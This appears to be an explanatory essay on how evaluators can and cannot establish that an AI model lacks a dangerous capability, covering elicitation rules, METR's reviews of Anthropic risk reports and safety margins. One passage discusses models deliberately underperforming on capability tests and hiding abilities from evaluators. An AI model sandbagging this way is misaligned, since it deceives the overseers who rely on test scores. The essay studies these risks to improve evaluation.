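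The test for trying can also overstate a model's ability, because inaccurate models often change their answers when a question is reworded. Suppose a model answers 100 sums. Rewording never changes its answers to 70 of them, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. Its answers to the other 30 change with the wording and are right half the time, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. The test treats those 30 as non-attempts, which leaves 60 correct answers out of 70, or 86 per cent. The score rises because the test excludes unstable answers, even though their instability is a reason to doubt the model's arithmetic. Discarding refusals can also inflate the score if the model tends to refuse difficult items.

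The distinction between competence and performance has its own problem, since an evaluator can always blame a failure on the conditions. In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators try several sets of conditions and conclude that the model lacks the ability if none works. But the model might still succeed under conditions they didn't try, so the account explains what "cannot" means without making it easier to prove that a model cannot do something.

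The boundary between a model and its conditions is also partly a convention, as Harding and Sharadin accept. They suggest counting whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. The two ARC-AGI-3 test setups differed in whether they kept the model's reasoning, so by this rule the memory was a condition. In a product that always kept the reasoning, the memory could count as part of the model. For practical decisions, the boundary should probably depend on what the person in question will have. For example, a customer gets the model with its filters, but a thief who copies the weights gets it without them.

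### What the rules ask of evaluators

Regulators can require a serious search for a prompt that works, though not proof that none exists. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Such methods include more computing time per question, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

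In terms of D(S, C, B), this requirement specifies the searcher S and widens the class C. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune the model, an evaluator can't stop after trying ordinary prompts. "State of the art" also ties the effort to a date, because last year's methods may no longer qualify. The budget B is much less definite. One developer might try a hundred prompts and another ten thousand, and both could argue they had minimised under-elicitation.

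The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The overview gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, so there has been little time to learn how much elicitation the Commission will consider enough.

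The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, also compared eight developers' practices in November 2025. The reported measures included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. Some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This scoring suits a test of danger because an attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one.

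Companies also have their own safety frameworks that require extra precautions when a model crosses a capability threshold, so a finding of "cannot" can determine which precautions apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold changes τ, so "below the threshold" may mean different things in two successive reports even if the tests are identical.

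The frameworks also have to cover the case in which a developer can't show that a model cannot do something. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, failing to show that a model cannot do something has no automatic consequence, and the company has to decide what to do each time.

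### Low risk because of limited abilities

An argument that a model is safe can depend heavily on the claim that it cannot do something. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic's report supports this in three ways: it argues that the models couldn't do it, that they wouldn't, and that safeguards would stop them. Its opening claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, presumably meaning the skills needed to do harm unnoticed.

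Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

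If the claims that models wouldn't do harm and that safeguards would stop them provide little support, the case for safety depends almost entirely on the claim that they couldn't. But that claim isn't independent of the first. A model with bad aims might deliberately do poorly on capability tests, so anyone who can't rule out such aims has to trust low scores somewhat less. Anthropic lists a similar problem among its limitations, saying that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

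The conclusion about the July models is still plausible, because hiding an ability consistently across many tests is difficult, and a little fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered the hidden abilities of Greenblatt's password-locked models. But the conclusion would not carry over to a much more capable model, which might do more harm and hide its abilities better.

METR's tests illustrate how hard it has become to establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a ceiling quickly. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities with these tasks. METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the general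 trend in capabilities, a little information from Anthropic, and the mistakes it had observed. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue.

Evaluators can reasonably base a "cannot" claim on a trend, which avoids some of the problems of relying on a failed search. If earlier models were far from a threshold and the new one is only a normal step ahead, it probably hasn't crossed the threshold, even if nobody has tried every prompt. But the trend is built from earlier measurements, so if evaluators under-elicited all the models to the same degree, the new estimate will be too low by the same amount. The flat scaling curves on BIG-Bench misled people for a similar reason.

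By November, it was disputed how close Anthropic's July models were to one of its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was part of a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in that study, saying that the information could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't weigh for themselves. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose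 full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### How large should a safety margin be?

Since the best result found so far is only a lower bound, a cautious evaluator adds a margin for what later searchers will find. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, provide a historical basis for one. They surveyed five kinds of improvement that developers can make after the initial training: tools, prompting methods, the software around the model, ways of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating data. To compare them, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*, g, defined by

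performance with the improvement, at training compute X = performance without it, at training compute g · X

Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. These figures match the range of 5 to 20 that UK AISI cites.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to a score on a test of dangerous skills. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, which adds about 12 points, and a twentyfold gain is 4.3 doublings, which adds about 22. If the danger threshold is 60 per cent, a model that scores 52 today looks safe but would reach about 64 after a fivefold gain. To allow for a twentyfold gain, the evaluator would have to require a score below about 38.

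This calculation is only a rough guide. The survey included no new experiments, and each improvement helped some tasks more than others. Researchers also tend to publish techniques that work, so the typical gain may be smaller than the surveyed ones suggest. Developers have since built some of the techniques, including written reasoning, into their models, so those techniques can't add the same gain again. The gain could also be larger, because several improvements may combine and the survey predates the long-running agents of 2026.

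More recent results give a margin for particular tests rather than a general multiplier. Keeping GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning between moves raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 30 points, and scores in McFadyen's study were still rising well beyond the usual token limits. Evaluators could plot scores against token budget for the test they are using and extend the curve to the budget of a well-funded attacker. This seems better than applying a multiplier from 2023 to a 2026 model.

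The margin should also depend on who can improve the model. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and warned that many actors could make such improvements. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this would be less than $1 million, which a medium-sized company could afford. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model after someone finds a better technique, so the margin has to cover any technique people may discover for as long as they use the model. A smaller margin may be enough for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can retest it and restrict access.

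### Stating the claim

A claim that others can check has to specify the task, the threshold, the class of prompts and setups, the searcher, the effort and the date. The table compares a claim that the school secretary might make with METR's statement about Mythos 5:

| Part | The secretary: "the model can write our messages" | METR: Mythos 5 is "likely unable" to automate the research |
|---|---|---|
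| Task | Turning teachers' notes into two-sentence messages to parents | Automating frontier research projects lasting several weeks |
| Threshold | Every date and amount correct in 95 of 100 new notes | "Fully and reliably", without a number |
| Prompts and setup | One written instruction of up to 100 words, no examples | Access through the developer's interface, prompts not described |
| Searcher | Office staff who don't program | METR, with a little information from Anthropic |
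| Effort | Twenty wordings in one afternoon | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task, number of attempts not given |
| Date | December 2026, for a named version of the model | June 2026 |

METR published only a brief summary, called its evaluation preliminary, and said that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information. Its statement is fairly clear about the task and the searcher but gives no success rate. That omission matters more, because a model that completed such a project one time in ten would not be reliable but might still be very important. In September, METR (2026) gave more detail about its effort on the next version, Mythos 5.1. It had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also edit the text, which METR then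 approved. With these details, a reader can judge how much it would mean if METR failed to find some capability.

Such detail is still unusual. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Specifying the six parts would let another evaluator refute a false claim that a model cannot do something, by finding a prompt in the stated class that reaches the stated threshold.

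A claim that a model cannot do something should include a date, because people keep finding better prompts after release even though the model's weights don't change. GPT-3, for example, looked far worse at multi-step arithmetic before people tested it with the prompt "Let's think step by step." The claim should also name the events that would require a new test, such as the discovery of a better elicitation method, an offer of fine-tuning to customers, or the theft of the weights.
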